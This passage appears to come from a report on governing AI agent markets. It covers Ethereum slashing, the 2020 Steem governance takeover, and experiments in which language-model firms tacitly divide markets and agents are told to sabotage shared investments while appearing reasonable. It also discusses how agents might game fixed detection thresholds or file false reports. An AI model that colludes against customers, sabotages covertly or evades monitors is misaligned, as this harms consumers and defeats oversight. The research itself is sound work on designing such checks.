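Unlock Blockchain put the loss at around 0.3 ETH per validator. This looks too high for the standard stake of 32 ETH, for which the two slashing penalties would total roughly 0.01 ETH and missed votes would add about 0.05 ETH. The figure would make more sense if the stakes were much larger or if it included other losses.

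Ethereum therefore slashed the keys that had signed conflicting votes, even though nobody had meant any harm. Its error rates are close to zero if the offence is defined as signing two conflicting votes, but much higher if it is defined as attacking the network. Under the penalty formula, operators lose little money for an honest mistake as long as few of them make the same one at the same time. People, rather than the slashing rule, found the duplicate machines and switched them off.

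### Harms that leave no proof, and mistakes that look like attacks

Censorship is the clearest harm that slashing misses. A validator that leaves a payment out of a block has signed one valid block and nothing that contradicts it. Its operator can say that the payment arrived late or offered too small a fee. No pair of signatures will disprove this, even if most validators have privately agreed to exclude the sender.

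Ethereum's developers have planned to prevent censorship rather than punish it. A feature called FOCIL would make it harder for block builders to leave out valid transactions. It was still the main feature planned for the upgrade after Glamsterdam in November 2026, but The Block reported that developers were debating whether to scale it back. One of them, Caspar Schwarz-Schilling, wanted to drop FOCIL and focus on defences against quantum computers.

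Other harms fall outside the voting rules. *MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident* (Jones, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the wallet provider MetaMask began withdrawing thousands of validators after their rewards had gone to an unexpected address. Redirecting rewards is not one of the three slashable acts, so the response had to come from MetaMask. Slashing also would not catch someone who crashed other people's validators. *Ethereum Gossipsub Bug Reveals Security Risks Beyond Consensus* (Smith, 2026) describes a flaw in the networking software that would have let an attacker do this remotely. The victims would have been penalized for missing their votes, and the attacker would not have needed to own a validator.

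A shared software bug can make honest validators look as if they are colluding. Ethereum's validators run on five independent programs: Prysm, Lighthouse, Teku, Lodestar and Nimbus. The Ethereum Foundation's *Specs as Models* (2026) points out that these programs must agree on every input, because even one disagreement can split the chain.

If one program runs 20% of the stake and a bug makes all its validators cast double votes, each validator loses 60% of its stake, the same penalty as if they had conspired. If the program runs a third of the stake, they lose everything. A less obvious bug could lead them to sign a link from epoch 10 to 11 on the wrong branch. A later vote on the right branch, from 9 to 12, would then be a surround vote, so they would have to choose between being slashed and sitting out votes while losing money for inactivity.

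Defenders of the rule usually argue that it gives operators a reason to choose less common software, which reduces the risk of a correlated failure. This seems right, but operators can only respond if they know what software others run and have good alternatives, and the penalty arrives after the bug has caused a failure. Copies of a single AI model could fail together in much the same way.

### When slashing can make an attack expensive

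Even when an offence leaves perfect proof, slashing works only if the proof arrives before the attacker has sold its stake. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) establishes when a protocol can guarantee this. A permissionless protocol lets anybody join under any number of names.

They start from the premise that attacks may be surprisingly cheap if nothing happens to the attacker afterwards. A third of Ethereum's stake is about 12.9 million ETH, worth some $33 billion at the price of early October 2026. If capital costs 3% a year, holding that much for a day costs only about $2.7 million, and the attacker can sell the ETH after the attack. Slashing is meant to raise the cost of an attack from about $2.7 million to about $33 billion.

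An attack might also be costly because it destroys confidence and the currency's price collapses, but that ruins honest holders as well. Budish and colleagues therefore ask for a stricter standard, "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse". If prices don't change, honest participants must always be able to recover their whole investment, and attackers who make the network confirm conflicting transactions must lose part of theirs. Whether any protocol can meet this standard depends on three things.

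| Honest validators | Messages between them | Attacker's share | Can a protocol guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May go offline without notice | Arrive within a known time | Half or more | No |
| Are always online | May take arbitrarily long | A third or more | No |
| Are always online | Arrive within a known time, possibly days or weeks | Less than two thirds | Yes, with slashing |

The first impossibility arises because participants must keep confirming transactions when others go offline. Suppose a network is split into two equal camps, one of them malicious. The malicious camp can cut itself off, privately confirm its own transactions as if the other camp had gone offline, and publish this history later. A newcomer then sees two complete histories, each from a camp that seems to have kept working while the other was absent, and cannot tell which camp lied. Any rule that punishes the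 malicious camp would therefore punish the honest camp if their roles were reversed.

If messages can be delayed for arbitrarily long, a third of the stake is enough for the earlier attack, in which 100 malicious validators sit between two honest groups of 100. The offence leaves proof, but neither group can see it until the two exchange messages. If that takes long enough, the attackers can withdraw their deposits and sell them first. Budish and colleagues prove the even stronger result that the attackers can then escape any loss, including from a price collapse, because they have already sold by the time the attack is discovered.

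Slashing can succeed in the remaining case if three conditions hold. The violation must produce a certificate of guilt, and honest validators must receive it before the attackers cash out and then agree on a new state of the ledger with the penalties applied. The last condition explains the limit of two thirds. If 200 of the 300 validators are malicious and the proof removes 100 of them, the other 100 still make up half of the remaining validators, so honest validators lack the majority needed to approve the new state.

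An attack is expensive but need not ruin the attacker, who only has to misuse a third of the total stake and can keep the rest of its validators' records clean. Larger attackers therefore risk a smaller share of what they own. An attacker with half the total stake loses two thirds of its holding, while one just below the two-thirds limit loses only about half.

Budish and colleagues prove the positive result for their own protocol, which resembles Ethereum but uses three rounds of voting to spread evidence of wrongdoing in time. They do not prove that Ethereum itself meets the standard, but their result explains some of its more unusual rules. The inactivity leak pushes validators to stay online, as the theorem requires, and the withdrawal delay ensures that stakes can still be slashed while people communicate. Under the current specification, at most 256 ETH can leave per epoch, or about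 57,600 a day. An attacker with a third of the stake would need over seven months to withdraw it all.

The theorem also leaves out whatever the attacker gains elsewhere. Even when detection is almost certain, as it is for a double vote, slashing deters an attacker only if the stake exceeds that gain. A trader might profit by betting on a fall in ether's price or by spending the same coins at several exchanges. A hostile government might be willing to lose $33 billion to carry out the attack.

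Slashing helps more clearly against bribery. Budish and colleagues describe an argument by Deb and colleagues in which an attacker owns no stake and pays validators to misbehave. Without slashing, a validator may accept a small bribe even if the attack leads to a price collapse, because its vote hardly changes whether the collapse happens. If the validator would lose its deposit for that vote, the bribe has to be much larger.

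### A fork as the last resort

If attackers control enough of the stake, the people who use Ethereum can still abandon them by forking the chain. Operators install software that follows a different branch, with different rules or balances from some agreed point, and this software can delete the attackers' stakes. The attackers may continue the old branch, but the value of its coins depends largely on which branch exchanges and businesses decide to recognise.

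Budish and colleagues design a recovery procedure that is an orderly version of this. Honest validators agree on a new starting block. It keeps all transactions from before the epoch of the violation and makes at least a third of the stake unspendable, with a certificate of guilt for every validator that loses money. The validators may have to communicate outside the network, and each round of messages could take days or weeks.

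Such a fork can target particular deposits on Ethereum, but it cannot single out particular miners' machines on Bitcoin, where voting power comes from specialised computing hardware. Bitcoin's users could change the puzzle that the machines solve, but this would make honest miners' equipment useless along with the attackers'.

A fork can also punish offences that slashing cannot, such as censorship by a majority. But then no certificate identifies the guilty, so people have to judge intent, which the slashing rules were designed to avoid. They may judge wrongly, or split into two camps that each keep their own chain. The software also doesn't prevent a popular majority from taking an innocent holder's coins. The threat of a fork is still credible, because users of another blockchain, Steem, forked it in 2020 after a new owner took control of its votes.

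## Voting and its capture: the Steem takeover of 2020

The fork on Steem ended a fight in which both sides used the blockchain's own voting rules against each other. Steem dates from 2016 and mainly supports social applications. The best known is Steemit, which resembles Reddit except that users earn the blockchain's currency, STEEM, for popular posts. Steemit Inc. developed both the blockchain and Steemit.

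### How Steem elects its rule-makers

Steem uses delegated proof of stake, in which coin holders elect a small committee of block producers who take turns adding blocks. This is faster than having every participant vote on every block, but *Why No Consensus on Consensus?* (2026) warns that it leaves a network open to cartels. As a safeguard, voters can move their votes to other candidates at any time.

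The details of the election turned out to matter a lot:

- Holders lock up coins to get voting power in proportion. Unlocking them takes thirteen weeks, in thirteen instalments.
- Each holder can vote for up to 30 candidates, and every one of those votes carries the holder's full weight.
- Holders can hand their voting power to a proxy. In an example from *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020), Alice and Bob each have $100 of stake and Alice makes Bob her proxy, so each of Bob's votes weighs $200.
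- The 20 candidates with the most support get seats, and a 21st seat rotates among the rest.
- Changing the rules takes 17 approvals from the committee.

The committee has very broad power over the rules. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues explain in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (2023) that producers on such blockchains can block accounts and reverse confirmed transactions. In November 2018, 16 of the 21 producers on EOSIO, a similar blockchain, approved replacing an account's private key to settle a dispute over who owned the account. Ethereum's slashing rule can take stake only when there are two contradictory signatures, whereas Steem's producers can act against an account whenever 17 of them agree.

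### Forty-four minutes

In early 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain TRON, bought Steemit Inc., hoping to bring its social network into TRON's. The purchase included the company's "pre-mined" coins, which the founders had received as a reward. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts them at about 20% of all STEEM, while *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on blockchain organisations, gives 30%. The company had promised never to vote with these coins, but Sun made no such promise, and the software did not enforce the company's.

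Steem's producers then enforced the promise with a software change, fork 0.22.2, which stopped five accounts, including the company's main one, from moving coins or voting for producers. Sun had not yet voted with the coins, so the restriction was preventive.

On 2 March 2020 Sun's side replaced all 20 elected producers and lifted the freeze. Li and colleagues (2023) reconstruct the 44 minutes from the blockchain:

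1. For 27 minutes, three accounts locked up coins worth $7,469,573 to get voting power. They and six other accounts all named the same proxy.
2. Over the next 8 minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had almost no other support. All 20 won seats, and each of the old producers fell exactly 20 places.
3. In the last 9 minutes, the new producers repealed the freeze with fork 0.22.5. The pre-mined coins immediately backed them, which made them very hard to remove.

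Sun could not use the pre-mined coins until the third step, so he needed somebody else's votes for the second. He got them from three cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which could vote with the coins they held for customers but had never done so on Steem.

Li and colleagues (2024) found the exchanges by searching for accounts that had not voted in elections for at least a year, then voted for a combination of candidates nobody had backed before. Nine accounts matched this pattern on 2 March. Eight of them changed their votes together, including the three exchanges and three of the frozen accounts. The exchanges were probably also the three accounts that locked up the $7.5 million, since the frozen accounts could not yet vote.

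Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes right after the takeover, and Poloniex withdrew its votes about two and a half months later. By then the withdrawal made little difference, because the pre-mined coins could keep the new producers in place.

Steem's users fought back. On the day of the takeover, a well-known member published a list of candidates to support. Within a day, voters made nearly 40,000 changes to their votes and proxies, a hundred times the usual number. Ten days later, every candidate on the list ranked in the top 25. But restoring the freeze would have taken 17 approvals, and the old producers decided they were losing.

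On 20 March they launched Hive, a fork that kept Steem's history but left out the pre-mined coins. In May, according to press reports at the time, Steem's new producers adopted another fork that confiscated several million dollars' worth of coins from dozens of accounts, some belonging to prominent opponents of the takeover.

### Why thirty votes each helped the attacker

Ignoring the rotating seat, Sun's side needed 17 of the 20 elected seats to change the rules, so the defenders could have blocked any change by holding four. The voting rule cancelled out this apparent advantage.

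Suppose the defenders have 100 coins and vote as a bloc. Each holder has 30 votes, so the bloc can put all 100 coins behind each of four candidates. An attacker with 100 coins can give each of 17 candidates the same support, because the same coins count in full for every candidate they back.

Now suppose each holder has only four votes. The defenders can still put 100 coins behind each of their four candidates. The attacker needs 100 coins' worth of support for each of 17 candidates, or 1,700 in total. Each coin counts only four times, so the attacker needs 1,700/4 = 425 coins.

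In general, let the committee have *n* seats, let a rule change need *t* approvals, and let each holder have *v* votes. Li and colleagues (2023) show that an attacker facing united defenders with voting power *p* needs

*p* × *t* × min(*v*, *n* − *t* + 1) / [(*n* − *t* + 1) × min(*v*, *t*)].

For Steem, *n* = 20 and *t* = 17. The result is *p* when *v* = 30, 1.7*p* when *v* = 10 and 4.25*p* when *v* = 4. Cutting *v* from four to one does not raise the result further, because the defenders then have to split their coins too. *Centralized Decentralization* (Jeong, 2020) likewise found that fewer votes per account make a takeover more expensive only up to a point.

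Real defenders are much less organised than this. More than half of Steem's voters used fewer than three of their 30 votes, and only about half of all coins were used in elections. When Li and colleagues simulated different rules using voters' actual choices, Steem was hardest to capture when each holder had a single vote. The simulation relies on a guess that voters would keep the candidates they had supported longest.

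The size of the hostile stake matters too. In December 2021 EOSIO's producers blocked the company Block.one from controlling its pre-mined coins, much as Steem's producers had done to Sun, and no takeover followed. EOSIO also gave each holder 30 votes, but Block.one's coins were only about 6% of the supply.

Li and colleagues (2024) also suggest a delay before votes take effect, which looks like the most useful change in Steem's case. The freeze would have stayed in force during the delay, leaving Sun with only the exchanges' votes while his opponents organised. Customers might also have put pressure on the exchanges, which had locked up coins that would take thirteen weeks to recover in full. But a delay also protects bad producers from voters who have good reason to remove them.

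Steem was not unusually easy to capture. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) examined four platforms whose token holders vote on proposals, and found that the top three or four holders could decide almost every vote. Buying enough tokens to change the result would usually have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That price is less of a safeguard than it seems, because Sun didn't have to buy the exchanges' coins. Buying control outright can also be cheap when turnout is low. *SoK* reports that an attacker took over the project Yuan Finance with 4% of its tokens.

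### The same powers in different hands

Freezing, voting and confiscation worked as the software allowed, no matter who used them. The old producers froze about a fifth of the currency, and the new ones released it and later took coins from their opponents. Neither group had to show that anyone had broken a rule, because Steem did not define any offences. The transactions were public, but whoever held 17 seats decided how to respond to them.

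It is also debatable who was misbehaving. Sun could say that a committee froze property he had bought before he had done anything with it. The producers could reply that everyone else had bought and used STEEM on the understanding that those coins would never be used to vote. I find the producers' argument stronger on voting alone, but it does not justify stopping Sun from selling or moving the coins, which the freeze also did.

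Designers of agent markets should worry most about the exchanges. In the earlier example of a harmful majority, sixty colluding agents expelled the other forty. On Steem, nine accounts were enough for the takeover, and some voted with other people's coins. Li and colleagues (2024) note that users knew about these large holdings all along but considered the holders neutral. An AI market could have the same weakness if a hosting company or wallet provider can vote on behalf of the thousands of agents it serves.

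### Did leaving for Hive correct anything?

Hive succeeded in one respect, since Sun's pre-mined coins had no power there. Of the 27 producers who led the rankings, 25 kept working on Hive after the split. Most of the largest voters left Steem within two months. Steem had two more surges in which dormant accounts suddenly started voting, while Hive had none.

Voting power was more concentrated in both communities after the split than it had been before the takeover. Li and colleagues (2024) credit each block to the voters who elected its producer, then find the smallest number of voters who together account for more than half of all blocks. That number fell from 49 to 2 on the day of the takeover and recovered to about 14 before the split. Immediately after the split, it was 29 on Hive and 5 on Steem.

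Sun kept Steem, its name and the coins. The new producers still had power over anyone who stayed or had coins there, as the confiscations showed. Hive is therefore better described as a successful escape than as a correction, because its members protected themselves but didn't stop the person they regarded as harmful.

Leaving would be an even weaker remedy for AI agents. Hive's founders could copy the entire ledger, so users kept their posts and balances. Agents that sell in a captured marketplace may not be able to take their customers or reputations with them, and their operators would all have to agree on where to go. Leaving also doesn't protect outsiders. If the remaining agents are attacking someone else's computers, the attack continues without the members most likely to object.

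### Putting agents' votes under pressure

Direct tests of voting among AI agents are still rudimentary. In one preliminary experiment, ten language-model agents decided over 30 rounds how to invest shared resources, using a noisy prediction market as a guide to which investments would do well. The researchers told between 0 and 90% of the agents to run the resources down while appearing reasonable. They compared direct votes, elected representatives and proxies that voters could reassign, similar to Steem's.

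Group decisions broke down only when the share of saboteurs was very high. This is weak evidence that voting is robust, because the saboteurs kept drifting back to cooperation despite their instructions. Six determined saboteurs out of ten could win every direct vote, so if a group survives with that many, its saboteurs cannot be very determined. The researchers presented the experiment as a demonstration of the method and left the full protocol for a later paper.

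Johnson's *Deliberative Curation*, the design in which agents vote on contributions to a shared knowledge base, has more detailed results. Its simulated agents are simple programs with fixed habits, not language models. Some are honest, some malicious, some faulty, and others approve everything or copy the voter with the highest reputation. The milder scenario has 40% honest and 10% malicious agents, and the harsher one has 25% honest and 20% malicious.

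Johnson's full design accepted fewer bad contributions than a simple majority vote. Its precision was 82.6% against the vote's 79.1% in the milder scenario, and 80.7% against 74.0% in the harsher one. Nearly one in five of the contributions it accepted still fell below the quality threshold. The design has four safeguards that can be compared with what happened on Steem.

**Limited weight for newcomers.** A new agent's vote counts for very little until the agent has built up a record. This rule would probably have defeated the vote of 2 March, because the exchanges had no record of voting on Steem. But coin holders would have had to accept that influence comes from past conduct rather than from coins. Sun could also have exploited a gap in the rule, because a buyer can acquire an account's reputation along with the account, and he had bought a company whose main account had voted in 2016.

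Fake identities are the other problem. If a newcomer's vote has a tenth of the weight of a trusted agent's, 1,000 new accounts match 100 trusted agents. Johnson admits that creating agents costs almost nothing, so the limit on newcomers' votes must be combined with registration costs or caps on new identities. The simulation did not test any of this, because no newcomers could join its population.

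It did test the broader idea of weighting votes by reputation. Removing the weights lowered precision by 3.2 percentage points in the milder scenario and 6.9 in the harsher one. However, agents gain reputation mainly by voting with the weighted majority. Johnson acknowledges that the argument for this rule is circular, since it assumes an honest weighted majority to show that the system favours honest agents. After a takeover like Steem's, agents who voted with the captors would gain reputation under the same rule.

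Sealing votes until the count would not have helped on Steem, although it was the most effective safeguard in Johnson's simulation, because the exchanges had already committed their votes to one proxy. It might even have done harm by hiding the attack from the defenders until it was over. Sealing votes may also help little where voters rarely copy each other. Johnson replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, a system on the social network X where people rate notes added to posts. The full design matched the real outcome 98.9% of the time, and a simple majority matched it 99.1% of the time.

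Under graduated sanctions, offenders face warnings, then limits on their activity, then suspension and finally a ban. Steem's freeze was a kind of suspension, and it failed because the suspended party found other votes and installed producers who lifted it. More levels of sanctions would not have changed that. Colluders can also use graduated sanctions against honest members by making false accusations.

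Johnson reports that no agent in the simulation triggered even the lowest sanction, and that switching sanctions off changed none of the results. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures, which show 3.3% of honest and faulty agents receiving serious sanctions in the milder scenario, and the same 3.3% in the version without sanctions. It is unclear what this figure measures, but it is not evidence of how often the system punishes innocent agents.

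Under quarantine, an agent that makes random errors temporarily loses voting weight while its operator repairs it, and this does not count as an offence. This is a sensible way to treat breakdowns, but Sun's takeover was deliberate and well organised. A tenth of the simulated agents were faulty, but Johnson never ran the simulation without quarantine, so its effect is unknown.

Johnson's central program, which applies the rules but has no vote, would have mattered more on Steem. A captured majority could fill the knowledge base with rubbish, but it could not vote to lift its own suspension, as Steem's new producers in effect did for Sun. However, everyone has to trust whoever runs the program. *SoK* describes a case where that kind of power helped. Attackers tried to drain an organisation's treasury through its voting system, but failed because the original developers could veto any proposal.

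## Fines against collusion in a simulated market

Steem's block producers could freeze or confiscate coins without showing that anyone had broken a rule. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested a system in which a program imposes fixed fines for written offences. The agents run competing firms, and the main offence is dividing the market instead of competing for it.

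### What collusion costs in a two-firm market

The experiment uses a Cournot market, where each firm decides how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms can each make products A and B. The price of each product is 100 minus half the number of units on sale. Firm 1 makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs.

If the firms compete, each picks its most profitable output given what the other produces. For product A, with outputs *q*₁ and *q*₂, this means

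*q*₁ = 60 − *q*₂/2 and *q*₂ = 50 − *q*₁/2.

Solving the two equations gives about 46.7 units from Firm 1 and 26.7 from Firm 2, at a price of 63.3. The firms' roles are reversed for Product B, so each firm earns about 1,444 a round.

Suppose Firm 1 stops making B and Firm 2 stops making A. Each then has a monopoly, so it makes 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800. Customers get fewer units and pay more for them. Their consumer surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by about 889 a round. The firms gain 711 of this, and nobody gains the rest.

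These cost and demand figures come from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), which the experiment was designed to replicate. In that study, firms run by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 specialised almost completely in all ten reported runs with unequal costs, even though they could not message each other.

### Three regimes

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash to run the firms. Three pairings matched a model with itself and three matched different models. Each firm's prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit and a history of prices, quantities, profits and market shares from up to 30 past rounds. The firms could also leave themselves notes.

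Each pairing ran 15 times under each regime, making 90 runs per regime:

- **Ungoverned:** the prompt contained no rules on collusion.
- **Written prohibition:** the prompt banned coordinated output cuts and market division, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firm's decisions. No penalty followed.
- **Enforced rules:** a program watched the market and fined offenders, and every firm received a notice each round about its own status and its rival's.

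The researchers sorted runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing two measures of market division with the competitive outcome. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm splits its output between the products, and concentration is how far one firm dominates a product. In the example, a competing firm devotes 64% of its output to its cheaper product. A run counts as severe if either firm exceeds about 84%, or if concentration is high enough.

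| Measure | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier (standard deviation) | 3.10 (1.06) | 3.02 (1.05) | 1.82 (0.93) |
| Strong or severe division | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in mean tier from ungoverned to enforced runs is roughly 1.0 to 1.6. But runs with the same models probably resemble one another, so the researchers also treated each of the six pairings as a single observation. All six improved, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairings. The effect on market division therefore looks real, although almost a quarter of the governed runs still ended with strong or severe division.

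### Why the written prohibition did so little

The prohibition lowered the mean tier by only 0.08. With 90 runs per regime, the results are compatible with anything from a 20-point fall in the rate of severe division to a 9-point rise. The prohibition's effect also varied by model. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

The researchers' explanation is that a prohibition doesn't bind agents whose incentives favour breaking it. A firm that ignored the prohibition kept all its profit. The text containing the prohibition also told firms to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit, and a firm that dropped its more expensive product could reasonably think it was following that instruction.

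As well as changing the incentives, the enforced regime sent each firm notices with its review status, the number of clean rounds it needed and instructions on what to do ("Diversify across commodities"). No regime sent these notices without fines, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines and how much from clearer instructions. Repeating it with the same notices and a fine of zero would help to separate the two effects.

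In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) put language models in simulated government posts and similarly found that light safeguards did not consistently prevent severe failures. But they report no results comparing runs with and without their written anti-corruption charter, so the study adds little on this point.

### One violation, from signal to restored standing

The enforced rules take the form of a "governance graph", a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. One program, the Oracle, looks for violations using fixed thresholds. Another, the Controller, applies the sanctions. Suppose Firm 1 has stopped making product B:

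1. The Oracle reads the public quantities and market shares. It looks for firms that change output together, firms whose quantities stay unusually close, high concentration and high specialisation. Firm 1 crosses the specialisation threshold, so the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence.
2. The case cites a rule that firms must choose their quantities independently. The graph allows a move from "Active" to "Warning", so the Controller makes the move and records it in a log that nobody can edit.
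3. The warning costs nothing. Firm 1's next notice says it is under review and advises it to diversify.
4. If the division continues, the Controller takes 35% of Firm 1's profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of 200. On a profit of 1,800, the three levels come to 630, 1,350 and 1,800.
5. Persistent coordination can lead to suspension, for example for five rounds, during which the firm produces nothing.
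6. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can earn a credit with two clean rounds in a row and spend it to lower its fine by one level. It gets no relief while concentration stays above a set limit. After a short period as "Rehabilitated", it is Active again.

Each firm earns 356 more per round by dividing the market than by competing. By the deterrence condition, the lowest fine removes this advantage if the Controller imposes it in at least 56% of rounds, and the highest fine removes it if imposed in at least 20%.

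The threat of fines rarely prevented offences from the start. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, but only 30 credits. In runs with any enforcement, the first sanction took effect around round five. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid 3,028 in fines and still had no clean rounds towards its recovery.

The Controller also refused 244 requests for suspension because the coordination had not lasted long enough. These refusals were sensible because suspending one of two firms gives the other a monopoly on both products.

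### A regulator outside the market

The firms had no part in enforcement and could not report each other, vote on a case or change a rule. The researchers set the detection thresholds, tested several versions of the sanctions, and fixed the final version before the runs they reported. The Controller could always collect a fine, and a firm could not leave or register under another name. The experiment is therefore evidence that an outside regulator's sanctions can change agents' behaviour, but it doesn't show much about whether agents would govern themselves.

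Ng and Shen (2026) compare the two in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. In their market, 18 agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3 barter three goods, and any agent can take a partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51, the researchers added agents programmed to always cheat, until 16 of the 34 agents were cheaters. The scores below are the honest agents' average gains, added up over 200 rounds.

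| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Neutral mediator carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| Governance graph, adapted from *Institutional AI* | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Agents pay a fee to file complaints | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

When agents had to pay to punish or accuse one another, honest agents did worse than with no mechanism. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents leaving others to pay for punishment, and to the filing fee and the risk of being fined for an invalid complaint.

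The governance graph scored only 7% above communication alone, a gap that may be due to chance because each arrangement was run only once. Fines could not deter agents programmed to cheat, and a suspension lasted only three rounds. The graph's rules also counted very low trading as a warning sign, so an honest agent that stopped trading to avoid cheaters could have been fined.

The mediator did best, probably because neither side could cheat once both had delegated the trade to it. This fits Baum and colleagues' argument that designers should make violations impossible where they can specify them in advance.

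### Raising the penalty

A simpler simulation shows how the size of a penalty matters. Idowu and colleagues take it from *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024). Two platforms, each serving both buyers and sellers, set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price and increasingly chooses the prices with the best estimates. The platforms learned to collude without communicating.

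Chica and colleagues then added a penalty to the learning rule that applied whenever a platform's price exceeded the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose and came close to zero at high penalties.

This supports the basic logic of fines, but under very favourable conditions. The program detects every high price, and the penalty directly changes what the platform learns. A real regulator can't directly change what another company's agent learns and would have to fine its owner instead. The rule also doesn't test for collusion, so a platform that charged more for a better service would be penalised too.

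### Telling collusion from habit and useful cooperation

Besides attribution and changing identities, Idowu and colleagues describe two more difficulties with sanctioning AI agents. Agents may adapt to escape detection, and collusion can be hard to tell from beneficial cooperation (the "boundary problem"). Agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating, and harsh penalties may discourage cooperation that helps everyone. Detecting collusion also requires a baseline for competitive behaviour, which may not exist in a new kind of market.

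Even a Cournot market, where economists can calculate that baseline, has this problem. Two honest firms with equal costs would produce the same quantities every round, which could trigger the Oracle's signal for firms that stay unusually close. Specialising can also be useful. When the firms in the example compete, each makes 26.7 units of the product that its rival could make for 10 less per unit. Dividing the market saves them about 533 a round together. Customers lose out because the firms cut total output, which specialising doesn't require.

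The tiers in *Institutional AI* measure how firms share the market rather than what customers pay, and the two can diverge in either direction:

- In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the figures above, 85 units of each product would then sell at 57.5, which is less than the competitive price of 63.3. The tiers would still class this as severe collusion.
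- If both firms instead made 30 units of each product, customers would pay the full monopoly price of 70. Each firm would earn 1,500, more than it does by competing. But neither firm would be specialised and neither product concentrated, so the run would fall in tier 0.

The reported profits raise the same doubt. Ungoverned pairs earned an average of 79,829 per run, less than competing firms would earn in 28 rounds. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the earlier study, the pairs earned about 55% of what competing firms would have made. Profits were lower still under the enforced rules, but fines could account for some or all of that drop. The study gives no average prices, so it shows that enforcement reduced market division, but not that customers benefited.

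Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, propose a better test for collusion. A cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the others. Tran and Yu therefore copy a running market, force one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compare how its rival behaves in the copy and the original. Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the test cuts one price to 1.63. A rival that enforces the cartel might drop to 1.63 in the next round of the copy while still charging 1.81 in the original.

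One group of small language models trained against a rival that copied the agent's last price, and another trained against a rival that kept undercutting it. When agents from each group played copies of themselves, both groups could earn almost the full monopoly profit, so prices and profits alone could not show that they responded differently to price cuts. The first group ignored the cuts. In the second, agents from four of the nine training runs matched them closely enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

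Of nine language models that were prompted but not trained for the market, only one enforced high prices. Most of the others followed crude rules. Some changed their behaviour when the researchers multiplied every price by ten, which should make no difference to a firm that understands its market.

High prices hurt customers whether they come from a profitable cartel or from an agent that misreads the market. Fines make sense against the cartel, but the agent may only need better information. Tran and Yu's test can distinguish the two cases, but it requires copying both the market and the agents, and a regulator could rarely copy agents that belong to other people.

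### Hidden coordination and harm outside the data

The Oracle has one advantage against secret coordination, because it doesn't need to read the agents' messages. Two firms that secretly agreed to divide the market would still show up as specialised.

Adaptation is a bigger threat, because agents that learn which patterns bring penalties may change the pattern and keep the profit. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits as well as audits triggered by suspicious data, so that agents cannot predict when someone will check. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that firms might game its fixed thresholds, but it did not test firms told to evade detection, and its firms had no private channel for making a plan.

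Attribution was unusually easy because every unit had a known producer. Even so, the GPT-5 Mini firm had paid 3,028 in fines while its rival's status was "Clear", although a firm cannot divide a market alone. In larger groups, each agent's contribution may be too small to notice. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) criticises this line of research for relying on heavily restricted markets, often with two agents and fixed rules of interaction.

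Many harms need not change quantities or market shares in any recognisable way, including misdescribed goods, leaked customer records and hacking split into separate tasks, as in GTG-1002. The researchers suggest that the same graph could handle forum moderation or disinformation if designers replaced the detectors. The graduated warnings and fines would be easy to reuse, but detectors for harms like these would be hard to build.

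When outsiders can't see an offence, the participants may be the best witnesses. Competition authorities therefore offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European price-fixing cartel. They suggest giving immunity to the first AI agent that reports collusion and supplies its logs. But an agent may have learned to collude without representing its behaviour as collusion, in which case it wouldn't know to report it. Others might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.

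## Peer reports and removal in three simulated environments

Any rule that lets a report remove a competitor gives agents a reason to file false ones. Ye and Steinhardt measured how far language-model agents exploit such a rule, then tested four ways of making it harder to exploit. In each run, half the agents are good and half bad, and they compete for up to 15 rounds. The researchers ran each set-up with eight random seeds, in three environments:

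- In marketing, 16 to 64 agents each write an advertisement every round. A language model plays 64 users, who each pick one favourite advertisement or none, and an agent's score is the number of users who pick it. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, ban deceptive claims and several kinds of harmful content.
- In the chatbot environment, the simulation pairs agents at random and gives both the same user request. Five simulated users vote for the better answer. The rules, adapted from OpenAI's policies, ban harmful help and deception, and also require answers to be useful and accurate.
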